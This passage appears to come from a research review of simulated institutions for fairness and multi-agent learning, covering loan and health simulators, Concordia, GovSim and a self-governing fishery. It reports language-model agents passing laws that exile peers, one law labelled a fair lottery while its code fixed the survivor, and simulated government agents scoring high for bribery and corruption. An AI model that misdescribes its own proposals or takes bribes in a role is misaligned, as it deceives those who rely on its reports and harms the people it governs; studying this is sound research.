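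The employer also had a reason to reduce salary gaps, because the shared objective penalised them, but the incentive would not directly raise pay under the published formula. Repeating the training with incentives fixed at zero, and again with grades held constant, would show how much each contributed. The reversal shows that one agent's policy can change substantially while others are learning, but its cause is uncertain.

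#### Training one department or all three

The most direct test of multi-agent learning used the loan environment. Lazri and colleagues started with fixed policies for all three departments. The payment queue was random, and the other two agents used good constant settings found by a systematic search. They then let one department learn while the others kept their fixed policies, and finally trained all three together, which gave the highest value of the shared objective.

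The result suggests that a bank can do better by adapting several decisions instead of one. It does not show that three separate agents are better than a single decision-maker for all three departments. The training method already samples the agents' weights together and selects them by one common score. The paper notes that a single model could take in every observation and produce every action. Comparing that model with three separate ones would test whether dividing the decisions between agents helps.

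The same experiment also shows a problem with the objective. The search for good constant settings set the approval threshold to zero for both groups, and the learning admissions agent also came to approve nearly everyone. This eliminates the approval gap, but Liu and colleagues warned that lending too freely can harm the group a fairness rule is meant to help. The debt agent learned to balance relief against profit and keep default rates similar across groups. Lazri and colleagues do not report whether the disadvantaged group's qualification scores rose or fell under the learned policy, so it is unclear whether the policy avoids the delayed harm that motivated the simulator.

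### How much of the result comes from the code

Lazri and colleagues built the environments from real data, which they resampled to make the differences between groups larger. This helps when testing an algorithm, because a very small gap would be hard to distinguish from chance. Because of the resampling, though, neither the size of a simulated gap nor the amount an intervention reduces it is an estimate for real applicants or patients.

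The strength of an intervention often comes directly from a number in the program. In the health environment, the chance that a healthy person falls ill in one step is

0.4 × (1 if uninsured, 0 if insured) + 0.08 × health risk score

with a risk score between 1 and 5. For someone with a score of 2, the chance is 16% with insurance and 56% without. Universal insurance could hardly fail to reduce illness in this environment. Mentoring similarly adds 0.3 to a student's grade average by assumption, and higher grades make students less likely to leave. The tests with fixed interventions mainly confirm that the program does what its designers intended. Lazri and colleagues present them as this kind of check, which is necessary, but it provides no evidence that mentoring or insurance would have the same effect elsewhere.

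A coded response can also explain an otherwise surprising policy. The insurer learned to set premiums near the maximum of $1,000, while the planner subsidised them. The intended chance that a family accepts an offer appears to be

1 − *e*^(−income ÷ (premium × family size))

although the published formula omits the minus sign, without which the result would be negative. If the program uses yearly incomes, a family of four with $40,000 accepts a $1,000 premium more than 99.9% of the time. With monthly incomes, the figure is 57%. In the first case, high premiums would be the obvious choice because almost nobody refuses them. Lazri and colleagues emphasise the subsidies, but the units in this formula may explain much of the result.

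The published rules also leave it unclear how debt relief prevents defaults. Borrowers pay a certain share of whatever the bank requests, and default depends on the percentage they leave unpaid. A borrower who pays 85% is 15% short whether the instalment is $100 or $80. The relief must therefore work through some other part of the program, such as a change in the borrower's finances.

The simulated applicants, patients and students do not learn. They follow probabilities that the programmer or a statistical model supplies, while the institutions adapt to them. This may be adequate for a hospital queue, where patients have little control over when a bed becomes free. It is riskier for loans, because real applicants can look for another lender or stop applying after several refusals.

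Giving every agent the same objective also removes many disagreements that make institutions hard to manage. A private insurer might want fewer high-risk customers while a public planner wants them to have coverage. In the experiments, both share the objective of profit, low mortality and small gaps between regions. The framework can give each agent its own reward and fairness measures. However, Lazri and colleagues leave competition and partly conflicting interests to future work, so the existing experiments test coordination between institutions more than negotiation.

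They answer concerns about realism by saying that researchers can replace any part of the environments. Someone who thinks the effect of insurance is too large can reduce the 0.4 or substitute a better model of illness. This is an advantage over a simulator that nobody else can inspect or change, but it does not make the reported results more realistic. With so many possible settings, one plausible setting may favour hospital beds and another public health, and a researcher then needs evidence from outside the simulator to choose between them.

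### Whether the added detail is worth it

Lazri and colleagues object to simply adding group labels to existing games. They are right about questions that involve waiting lists or loan repayments, which most games do not contain, but simpler environments can still help researchers study group fairness. In *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues add penalties for group unfairness to a common learning method. The penalties cover both past disparities and the fairness of future decisions. One of the two test games is the berry-planting world Allelopathic Harvest.

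Liu and colleagues' result is an even stronger argument for simple models. They needed only two groups, one bank and one round to show how a well-meant rule can lower a group's credit scores. A larger simulator is worth building if additional stages or decision-makers change the conclusion.

Researchers could test this by comparing the lending policies that agents learn in the two versions of the loan environment. Lazri and colleagues used the simplified version to find out why some algorithms failed. If agents learn the same approval thresholds in both versions and leave both groups with similar scores, the queue and repayment system add little to a study of approvals. If agents learn stricter thresholds in the full version, researchers could remove the queue, then the debt agent, to see which one caused the change.

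They could do the same with the agents' objectives. An insurer rewarded only for its profits might charge more in unhealthy regions, and the planner might have to redirect its subsidies. If this reversed the ranking of two public policies, using separate agents would have produced a result that a single decision-maker with one objective could not. The reversal would be more convincing if it also appeared when insurance had weaker effects, regional differences were less exaggerated and patients responded more strongly to price.

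## Simulated communities of language-model agents

Language-model agents can object to a rule, promise to obey it or propose a different one, which the borrowers and patients in Lazri and colleagues' simulators can't do because they follow formulas. At each step, a program gives a large language model a written description of the agent's situation and past, and the model's written reply becomes the agent's action.

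### Acting in words

Unlike a reinforcement learner, a language-model agent starts with norms, because its model was trained on a vast amount of human writing about work, fairness and law. In *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) describe the agent as deciding by answering three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the agent is, and what such a person would do here. The agent does not work out which action would bring the most reward. It can adapt within an episode because the program stores past events as text and includes the relevant ones in the model's prompt. But the model itself usually stays the same, so these adaptations don't carry over to the next episode.

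In the fishing village, reinforcement learners learn to break the one-net rule whenever the fine is smaller than the extra catch. A language-model agent may keep obeying it, perhaps because its prompt describes an honest fisher. It may also accuse a neighbour, promise to stop next week or draft an exemption for poor households, even though nobody programmed these as actions. Researchers can therefore study argument, promises and written rules, but they lose a dependable test of incentives. If an agent may obey even when the fine is weak, its obedience is little evidence that the fine is large enough.

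Vezhnevets and colleagues see another advantage of language-model agents over game theory, which requires the modeller to specify in advance what every combination of actions is worth to everyone. A researcher could instead use the agents to study whether sharing a resource leads a group to write laws at all. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest simulating gold-rush California and medieval Iceland, where legal order may have arisen without central enforcement.

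However, repeating an experiment with language-model agents takes much more computation than repeating one in a grid world. For *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) had about 70 hours of computing time to repeat part of an experiment, so they ran each original setup only three times, for at most twelve steps. Most findings about these communities come from between three and a few dozen runs.

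### Concordia and its game master

Concordia is a free library for building simulated communities of language-model agents. Vezhnevets and colleagues modelled it on tabletop role-playing games, in which players say what their characters try to do and a game master decides what happens. In Concordia, the game master is a program built around a language model, and it serves as the environment.

Suppose an agent writes that Ana sets a second net at the reef after dark. The game master checks the state of the world, decides the outcome and records it as an event, such as "Ana lands 16 crates, and the guard sees her lantern". It then decides which agents observe the event and updates the grounded variables, quantities such as money, votes or the fish stock that the program tracks exactly. If Ana tries to buy a third net with money she doesn't have, the game master tells her agent that the action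 is invalid.

This makes it easy to simulate situations that would take months to program, but it also makes some physical outcomes depend on a language model's output. Whether the guard sees the lantern, for example, could vary with the fisher's name. Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that language models probably reproduce stereotypes of social groups. In a study of discrimination, a biased game master could produce unequal enforcement before any guard had made a decision. Concordia lets researchers avoid this by replacing the relevant judgement with an ordinary formula.

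Dizaji used Concordia for the language-model version of the economy in which workers vote on materials. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes a public contest in 2024 that was also based on Concordia. Twenty-five teams wrote agents for five kinds of situation, including workers deciding whether to strike and village elders negotiating an alliance against raiders. The average score in the final test was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

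The low scores are weak evidence about language models in general. Every team had to use Gemma 2, a small model with nine billion parameters, which sometimes failed to produce a usable answer. Several teams also reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so the teams may have tailored the agents too closely to those scenarios.

### GovSim's shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, which has simpler rules and leaves less to a model's judgement. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, the program carries out the choices and publishes them, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. If the stock falls below five tonnes, fishing ends permanently. The group can take 50 tonnes a month from a full lake, or ten each,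 without reducing the stock.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this fishery and on two versions of the same problem, one about grazing and one about river pollution. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all twelve months in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus managed 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo 40%, while most of the others exhausted the resource within a month or two. Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

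When Piatti and colleagues prevented the better models from communicating, overuse rose by 22%. In another test, they told agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated sustainable amount, and communities survived four months longer on average. They present this as a form of moral reasoning, in which agents consider what would happen if everybody did the same. But the message also gave agents the sustainable amount, which they would otherwise have had to calculate. When models had to choose a catch alone, none chose a sustainable one more than 30% of the time, so supplying that number may have helped at least as much as the moral reasoning.

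GovSim also shows that an equality score can be misleading on its own. Groups running on Llama-3-70B destroyed the lake's fish stock in the first month of every run, yet they scored 90.7 out of 100 for equality, close to GPT-4o's 94.4, because they had shared the catch fairly evenly.

Piatti and colleagues let a selfish newcomer join four established GPT-4o agents. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7. The established agents could complain about the newcomer but could not fine or expel it.

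Curvo and colleagues confirmed the main results for the fishery. They also tested mixed groups and found that a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, could lead the weaker GPT-4o-mini to behave more sustainably. A researcher who tests only identical agents would miss this influence.

### Laws written as code

GovSim-SelfGovern gives the agents the powers that GovSim's residents lacked. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, built it to let five agents govern the fishery for up to twelve rounds. If *Sₜ* is the stock at the start of round *t*, *Rₜ* the total catch and *Cₜ₊₁* the lake's capacity in the next round, then

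*Sₜ₊₁* = min(*Cₜ₊₁*, 2 × max(0, *Sₜ* − *Rₜ*))

Each agent needs seven units of fish per round. An agent that catches less must make up the difference from its savings. If it can't, it is counted as starved and leaves the game permanently.

After fishing, the agents make law in five steps:

1. They discuss the situation in ordinary language.
2. Each agent may propose one law, written as a short Python program. A law can cap catches, set penalties, move savings, spend from a common treasury or remove agents from the group.
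3. The program tries each law on a copy of the world. If the law fails, for instance because it creates fish out of nothing, its author can revise it up to twice.
4. The agents see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, then vote. A majority passes it.
5. The law runs automatically in every later round until the agents amend or repeal it.

In Ostrom's terms, the agents can write boundary, choice and payoff rules, while the experimenter fixes the main aggregation rule, majority vote. Enforcement still requires nothing from the agents and never fails, because the program detects every catch above a cap and applies the penalty.

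Rehm tested eight models, two from each of four developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini, Qwen 3.5 122B and Flash, and Mistral Large 3 and Small 4. Each model ran five times in each condition, so each percentage in the table is based on 40 runs.

| | Abundance | Duress | Fatal scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity the lake settles at | 100 | 65 | 56 |
| Sustainable catch per round | 50 | 32.5 | 28 |
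| Needs of five agents per round | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Survival without starvation, no laws | 52.5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Survival without starvation, with laws | 75.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |

Self-government seems to help when there is enough fish, though the evidence is not strong. The gain under abundance has a *p*-value of .035, which rises to .211 after correction for the six comparisons Rehm ran. The effect also varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successful runs to four out of five with laws, accounting for four of the nine additional successes. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time with or without laws, and Mistral Small 4 did worse with them. Under duress and fatal scarcity, laws made no significant difference.

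The measure of success counts exile as survival, so it needs care. Only one of the 40 self-governing communities under fatal scarcity finished without starvation, and it did so by passing a law that removed four of its five members. The four included the law's author, and three of them voted for it.

The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code kept whichever agent had spent the fewest rounds in the game. All five had been there equally long, and Python leaves tied items in their existing order, so the survivor must have been the agent that came first in the program's list. As with the cleaning beams in Clean Up, an arbitrary order in the code determined who did well, but here an agent had written the code and a majority had approved it.

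### Feeding the group or shrinking it

Rehm tried three changes under fatal scarcity. One gave the models extended reasoning before they answered, another put 100 units in the treasury at the start, and the third let a single agent enact laws without a vote.

| Condition | Survival without starvation | Average survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no other change | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
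| Stocked treasury | 27.5% | 1.40 |
| One agent makes the laws | 15.0% | 0.47 |

Extended reasoning and the treasury have the same success rate, but all 11 successes with extended reasoning involved removing members, while ten of the 11 with the treasury kept all five agents. A benchmark that reported only success rates would not distinguish communities that removed members from those that fed them.

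The single lawmaker's result was not statistically distinguishable from that of majority rule. The single lawmaker also enacted slightly fewer laws per run than the majority did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of concentrated power.

### Why the exile laws failed

Agents often proposed removing members but rarely approved it. Of the 2,171 valid proposals in the ordinary self-governing runs, almost 17% were laws whose preview showed a particular agent leaving, and 1.6% of these passed. By comparison, 35.4% of catch caps and 23.4% of welfare measures passed.

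Rehm treats these votes as the main obstacle to saving the community. That is partly fair, since four agents need exactly the 28 units that the smallest lake can supply. But under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 exile laws that showed who would leave would have removed at least two agents. Some of these may have been necessary because the stock was already low, but others may have been bad laws.

Rehm took one law from a past run and changed the threshold at which it removed an agent. One version removed an agent immediately, so the ballot listed the victim, and it passed 8.3% of the time. The other would remove an agent in a later round, so the ballot listed no removal, and it passed 54.7% of the time. Two-thirds of the voters on the deferred version mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so most had not overlooked it. Showing voters the full code lowered approval of both versions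 but left a wide gap between them.

Further tests suggest that the delay mattered more than the name. When the ballot said only that one agent would leave immediately, 15% approved, compared with 9.3% when it named the agent. When the ballot named an agent who would be removed later, 32.6% approved, still far above the rate for immediate removal.

Rehm concludes that the form of a choice influences these agents more than their ethical beliefs do. However, a deferred removal is also a different policy, because it may never happen, and a voter could reasonably accept it while rejecting a certain, immediate one. Across all the experiments, agents enacted 66 exile laws that showed no victim at the time of the vote, and the community later removed someone in only 24 of those cases. Of the 31 laws that did show a victim, 28 led to a removal.

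Another test kept the law the same and added a short note to the prompt. Under fatal scarcity, agents approved their own removal 34% of the time without a note. Approval rose to 91% with a note praising sacrifice for the community and fell to 2.5% with one recommending self-interest. Some change is unsurprising because the notes were instructions about what to value, but a swing this large makes it hard to conclude that the models have any stable willingness to be removed. A note requiring evidence of an offence and a prior warning reduced support for removing another agent by 28 points. This looks more like ordinary rule-following, since the proposed exile met neither condition.

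The experiment can't show discrimination because it has no demographic groups, though adding them would be simple. Of the 701 exile laws, 689 named nobody in their code, but such a law can still mainly affect one family, for example if it removes whoever has the smallest savings.

### Simulated governments and corruption

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) uses Concordia to study abuses such as taking bribes, which Rehm's agents cannot do. Each agent plays a whole public body, such as a treasury, a parliament or a central bank. The paper labels its three sets of bodies communist, socialist and federal. The communist set concentrates power in the executive and plans the economy centrally, the socialist set has an elected parliament and a mixed economy, and the federal set separates the executive, legislature and courts. These scenarios are simplified and do not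 represent particular countries.

A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the transcripts in segments and scored each segment for signs of corruption. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment passed a threshold for severity and confidence. The table shows the share of failed runs for four of the six models tested. Each figure is based on 8 to 12 runs.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
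|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the form of government matters more than the choice of model, except where a model fails almost every time. In support of this, the socialist template had the lowest rates for the first three models. But the worst template differed between GPT-5 mini and Claude, and those two models were 47.5 points apart under the communist template. There were also so few runs that the 95% confidence interval for Claude's 80% extends from 44% to 97.5%.

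The templates differ in many ways at once, including the number of agents (21, 23 and 28), so the experiment can't show whether elections, courts or the size of the government caused the difference in outcomes. It also doesn't support the paper's suggestion that more capable models overwhelm institutional limits. The four-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable, had the lowest failure rate under two of the three templates.

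The scoring model may also have inflated the rates. In a check against human judgements of 200 segments, people agreed with 82% of the model's positive findings, and the model found 74% of the segments that people considered corrupt. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru infer that the reported rates are, if anything, too low. This may be true of single segments, but one false alarm is enough to fail a whole run. If all 28,112 segments came from the 180 runs in the main experiment, each run had about 156 on average. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest run of that length would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 79%, chance of failing. The severity and confidence thresholds should remove some false alarms, but the paper does not report how many honest runs would still fail.

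It is also unclear whether the judge counted only corruption by the agents or also corruption they described. The agents are public bodies, but one of the paper's examples describes fuel smugglers bribing transport officers. A ministry that reported such a crime might have contributed to a finding of corruption. A fairer count would separate what an agent did from what it described.

GovSim-SelfGovern largely avoids this problem because its program counts fish, votes and removals directly. When Piatti and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to classify what GovSim's agents said to one another, one of the researchers checked a sample of 100 labels and agreed with only 72% of them. Model judges are most useful for measuring what a program can't count, but the final results they produce need to be checked against those from human judges.

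### Wording and familiar stories

Small changes in wording can change the results even when the rules and payoffs stay the same. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They described the same strategic character to the model in either a paragraph or a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The largest gap between formats was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only about one point for DeepSeek-V3.2, so testing DeepSeek alone would have missed the problem.

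Other details had less effect. Presenting the game's history in a different format, for instance, changed cooperation by less than ten points in most cases. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend testing the choices most likely to affect a particular claim, and testing more thoroughly when the claim concerns public policy. They also distinguish changes that should affect behaviour, such as who is connected to whom in a social network, from changes in presentation that should not. By this standard, Rehm's agents can reasonably vote differently when the lake shrinks, but it would be a defect if they did so because the same law appeared in a table.

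The order of moves in Clean Up showed that a simulation's results can depend on such details. Ye and colleagues accept that all simulations have this sensitivity, but say that other fields routinely check for it. Rehm used eight models and the same random seeds across conditions, but acknowledges that different prompts or memory designs could still change the results.

Many of the standard experiments also appear in language models' training text. Vezhnevets and colleagues consider it invalid to just ask a model to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, because its training text includes countless papers about that game. Many researchers disguise the game with a new story that has the same incentives. A shared fishery is almost as well known as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and GovSim's code has been public since 2024. But familiarity doesn't guarantee success. Claude Haiku 4.5, a later model, depleted the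 abundant lake in all five of its runs without laws, after 2.6 rounds on average.

Associations with familiar political systems could also affect the corruption study's results. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru removed the words "communist", "socialist" and "federal" from the prompts in extra runs with GPT-5 mini and saw broadly similar failures. But if the agents kept names such as Politburo and Gosplan, those names could still lead the model to reproduce the usual stories about that system. Neutral names for the public bodies would make a better control. Even then, only comparison with human data could show whether people in those positions would behave the same way.

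None of these experiments included the strongest models available by the end of 2026, and the gains from extended reasoning suggest that newer models could behave quite differently. They may not behave better, since Rehm cites several studies in which more capable models or stronger reasoning led to less cooperation. The votes on a fixed law would be the easiest results to update, because each ballot takes a single call to a model rather than a twelve-round game.

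## Which parts of institutions are missing

Rehm's agents can rewrite their catch limits but not the rule that a majority decides. Every simulated institution has a similar line between rules that agents can change and rules that the programmer has settled. The table shows where it runs in six environments, using Ostrom's seven types of rule. The entries mean:

- Absent: the environment has no rule of this type, or no action that such a rule could govern.
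- Fixed: the programmer sets the rule.
- Planner: an authority inside the environment sets at least part of it.
- Open: the agents bound by the rule can change it.
- A question mark: the entry is doubtful.

| | MetaDrive | Clean Up | AI Economist | EconGym | MAFE health care | GovSim-SelfGovern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Absent | Absent | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Absent? |
| Boundary | Fixed? | Absent? | Absent | Planner | Planner? | Open |
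| Choice | Fixed | Absent | Fixed? | Planner | Fixed | Open |
| Aggregation | Absent | Absent | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Information | Absent | Absent? | Fixed | Fixed? | Fixed | Fixed |
| Payoff | Fixed | Fixed? | Planner | Planner | Planner | Open |
| Scope | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent? | Absent | Fixed? |
| Who learns | Population | Population | Both | Depends on the task | Institutions | Neither |

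Payoff rules are the only type of rule found in all six benchmarks. GovSim-SelfGovern is the only environment that lets agents change a rule that binds them. No one in any of the six can create a new role, alter how decisions are made, change who must tell what to whom, or redefine which outcomes are allowed.

A planner that sets a rule often sets only part of it. The AI Economist's planner chooses seven tax rates, but the income brackets and the equal division of the revenue are fixed. EconGym's authorities have wider powers. Its pension authority sets the retirement age, which determines when people leave the worker role, and its central bank sets the share of deposits that commercial banks must keep in reserve.

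Most of the doubtful entries could be rules or physics. MetaDrive replaces a car that leaves the road, which could be an expulsion or the end of a drive. Workers in the AI Economist cannot walk through someone else's house, which could be a property right or a wall. Clean Up's fine is doubtful because it isn't tied to any offence. Hughes and colleagues explain that agents who dislike earning less than others have a reason to use the fine simply because it lowers the others' rewards.

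Which participants learn, listed in the last row, limits what each environment can show. In the health-care environment, the insurer, hospital and planner learn while patients follow formulas, so patients can't discover a new way around a rule. MetaDrive and Clean Up have the opposite limitation, because nobody enforcing a rule can learn to enforce it differently. EconGym's users decide who learns. In its main experiments, the households copied survey data, so when all three authorities followed established formulas, nobody learned. GovSim-SelfGovern's agents remember earlier rounds, but nothing trains their models.

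### Officials who err, play favourites or take bribes

In the health-care environment, the planner gives each region an insurance subsidy, and the program divides it among residents in inverse proportion to their household income per head. If a region had two residents, with incomes of $10,000 and $40,000 per head, the poorer one would get 80% of the money and so would prefer this formula to an equal split.

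Suppose an official now handles the payments, and half of the time takes a bribe from the richer resident and gives that resident the whole subsidy. The poorer resident's average share falls to 40%, so an equal split that leaves the official nothing to decide becomes the better policy for the poor. Honest mistakes could have the same effect if officials lost poor people's forms more often than rich people's.

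None of the six environments includes a corruptible official. The corruption study by Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru partly fills this gap because its simulated public bodies can take bribes, but it compares forms of government rather than the same public policy under honest and corrupt officials.

### Appeals and arguments about meaning

Agents in these environments cannot appeal decisions. Suppose a hospital wrongly puts 10% of patients in each of two regions too low in the queue. If 80% of the affected patients appeal in one region but only 20% in the other, and a review corrects every mistake that patients appeal, the final error rates are 2% and 8%. A fairness measure taken before the appeals would miss this gap.

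GovSim-SelfGovern has a limited form of review. The program runs every law again in each round, reverses any changes that break its fixed limits, and reports this to all the agents. This resembles the work of a constitutional court, but it covers only matters such as whether the accounts balance, and an agent that the others have exiled cannot appeal.

Its laws also leave little to argue about, because they are code that a computer executes as written. Rehm considers this an advantage. A law in ordinary language either goes unenforced or needs a program to translate it into actions, and whoever writes that program determines which laws are possible.

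Real officials have to interpret rules. In the fishing village, they might have to decide whether two nets tied together count as one. A boat lands 10 crates a day under a strict reading of the one-net rule and 16 under a lenient reading. If the guard is lenient with family A and strict with family B, family A lands 60% more fish, even though both families obey the rule as the guard reads it and neither pays a fine. A researcher who compared only the families' fines would conclude that enforcement was fair. The game master in Concordia can interpret a vague rule, so researchers could use that library to study disputes over what a rule means.

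### Evasion and exit

Workers in the AI Economist and households in Mi and colleagues' TaxAI can avoid tax legally but cannot conceal income. Researchers have studied concealment in agent-based models, whose simulated people follow rules written by the modeller. *Income Tax Evasion Dynamics* (2011) models large populations of taxpayers with several patterns of behaviour by adapting a physical model of magnetism, in which each particle tends to align with its neighbours. For given settings, audits become effective only above a threshold, and real audit rates may well be below it. Influence between taxpayers could also partly replace fines.

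A threshold like this could reverse the ranking of two policies. If a simulated government tried only small increases in audits, lowering tax rates might appear to encourage honesty more. With a larger increase, audits could appear more effective. The threshold is a reason to include audits in a learning environment, but it depends on the model's settings and doesn't estimate how many audits a country needs.

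Exit can have an even larger effect. Suppose one builder earns 70 coins, three gatherers earn 10 each, and a tax takes half of everyone's income and divides the revenue equally. The planner maximises equality × productivity, as in Zheng and colleagues' best-known version.

| | Final incomes | Equality | Productivity | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.4 | 100 | 40 |
| Tax | 47.5, 17.5, 17.5, 17.5 | 0.7 | 100 | 70 |
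| Tax, and the builder leaves | 10, 10, 10 | 1 | 30 | 30 |

The tax is much better than no tax if the builder stays, but worse if the builder leaves. Equality is perfect in the last row, but the gatherers earn no more than they did without the tax and have lost a customer. The AI Economist's planner can set taxes without this risk because its workers cannot leave. In the health-care environment, residents can refuse insurance, which is one kind of exit, but a fixed formula determines how often they do.

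### Several authorities over the same people

EconGym does the most to fill this gap. In one experiment, Mi and colleagues combined a tax authority using Saez's formula, a central bank using the Taylor rule (which sets interest rates according to inflation and output), and a pension authority using an International Monetary Fund rule. Compared with the tax authority alone, adding the central bank made the economy last longer, raised revenue and reduced inequality. Adding only the pension authority improved welfare in the short term, but lowered GDP and made the economy fail sooner. How well a tax formula performs can therefore depend on which other authorities are present.

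These authorities still have separate powers, whereas in many real disputes two bodies claim power over the same action. In the village, a second net brings in six extra crates, so a fine of four crates does not deter anyone, even if it is always imposed. If both the village and the national government impose that fine, the total is eight crates and the fishers stop using a second net. A researcher who tested either fine alone would conclude that it does not work. Testing the fines separately could also overestimate their combined effect, because each authority might leave the patrolling to the other.

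### The power to change the rules

A fine of 15 crates stops the use of second nets as effectively as a physical limit would, as long as the fine is certain and nobody can change it. But if the villagers can vote on the fine, and six of the ten households want the extra fish now, they could lower it to four crates. The second nets would then return, and a physical limit would protect the stock better.

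GovSim-SelfGovern fills much of this gap, but its agents work within limits they did not choose. The program rejects any catch limit that would leave an agent without the seven units it needs, counting its savings, but it allows the group to exile an agent. A community that wanted fewer members therefore had to pass an explicit exile law. The agents usually voted such laws down, though they might have been more willing to approve a quota that left someone to starve.

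The majority rule also affected the results. A unanimity requirement would have blocked the exile law that let one ordinary community get through fatal scarcity without starvation. Rehm lists other voting thresholds, private ballots and constitutional amendment among the changes that could alter the findings.

### Legitimacy

People see an authority as legitimate if they think it has the right to decide, and some may then obey it even when they could profit by cheating. Most learning agents have no such motive. Suppose a guard catches 30% of second nets and the fine is 15 crates. The expected fine is 4.5 crates, less than the six crates gained by cheating, so the agents cheat and the researcher recommends more patrols. If villagers are also reluctant to break a rule they voted for, and that reluctance is equivalent to losing two crates, their expected loss from cheating is equivalent to 6.5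 crates and they obey. The same patrols are then enough for a rule the village adopted, but not for one an outsider imposed.

Language-model agents come closest to showing this kind of motive. Rehm's agents were less willing to exile a peer without due process, but they were following a note in their prompt, so this is weak evidence that they regarded the procedure as legitimate. A programmer could easily add the reluctance worth two crates, but finding the right number would require research on people.

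### The same traders under five market rules

The village examples show that leaving out part of an institution could change a conclusion. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested how much rule changes affected outcomes in a small market of language-model agents. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade one unit per period. The total gain is largest, at 260 − 140 = 120, when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs. The price that balances supply and demand is between 65 and 70.

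Each agent knew its own value or cost and the public history of earlier periods. Chupilkin kept all of this the same and varied only how the agents traded:

- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer, and the program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- In a continuous double auction, agents arrive in random order, and each may accept an existing offer, make a new one or pass.
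- In a posted-offer market, sellers set prices and buyers accept one or pass.
- In a posted-bid market, buyers set prices and sellers accept one or pass.
- In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random, both name a price, and they trade if the buyer's is at least as high.

Four language models each played ten markets under every rule, with five periods per market, for a total of 1,000 periods.

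| Market rule | Share of possible gain achieved | Trades per period | Prices compared with 65–70 | Buyers' share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 2.55 | Second closest | Below half |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | 2.42 | Third closest | Below half |
| Posted offer | 66.5% | 1.52 | Far below | 83.7% |
| Posted bid | 66.2% | 1.41 | Far above | 14.3% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | 1.91 | Closest | About half |

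Prices alone would be a poor guide to how well these markets worked. Bilateral bargaining had the most accurate prices but lost the most potential gain, because many pairs could not agree. The double auction had nearly as many trades as the call market but achieved much less of the possible gain. Some of that loss must have come from the wrong people trading, since 2.42 trades per period among the right people would have achieved at least 80% of the possible gain.

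Strangely, whichever side set the prices gave most of the gain to the other side, often by making very attractive offers. A researcher who saw only the posted-offer market might conclude that these agents favour buyers, while one who saw only the posted-bid market might conclude that they favour sellers.

The ranking of the models also changed with the market rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first in the call market, with 100% of the possible gain, and first in bilateral bargaining, with 81%, but last in the double auction, with 35%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came last in the call market and bilateral bargaining, and second in the double auction. A benchmark with only one market rule would therefore have misled readers about which model trades best.

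Chupilkin used only one set of values and costs, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Each rule also required its own instructions, so some of the differences may reflect how well a model understood those instructions. The experiment is still good evidence that market rules can matter as much as the choice of agent. In Ostrom's terms, the five markets differ mainly in their choice, information and aggregation rules, and agents in the six environments cannot change the information or aggregation rules.

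### When an omission is harmless

A good argument for leaving most of this out is that models are useful because they omit things. Li and colleagues left photorealistic images out of MetaDrive so that it could run at 300 frames per second on an ordinary computer. Details such as realistic reflections are unnecessary when a simulated car senses its surroundings with laser beams.

Another drawback of adding officials and courts is that each new part needs numbers that may be unknown, such as the chance that a clerk takes a bribe. With enough unknown numbers, a researcher could produce almost any ranking of public policies by choosing their values. A small model also makes causes easier to identify, as in the taboo experiment.

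An omission is therefore a problem only if it changes the answer to the question that the researcher is asking. This can be tested:

1. State the conclusion as a ranking, for example "this tax is better than no tax".
2. Add the missing part in its simplest form, with a strength that can be increased from zero.
3. Train the agents again at each strength, because they may respond to the new part.
4. Repeat this with several random seeds, and find the strength at which the ranking changes.
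5. Compare that strength with what is known about the real institution.

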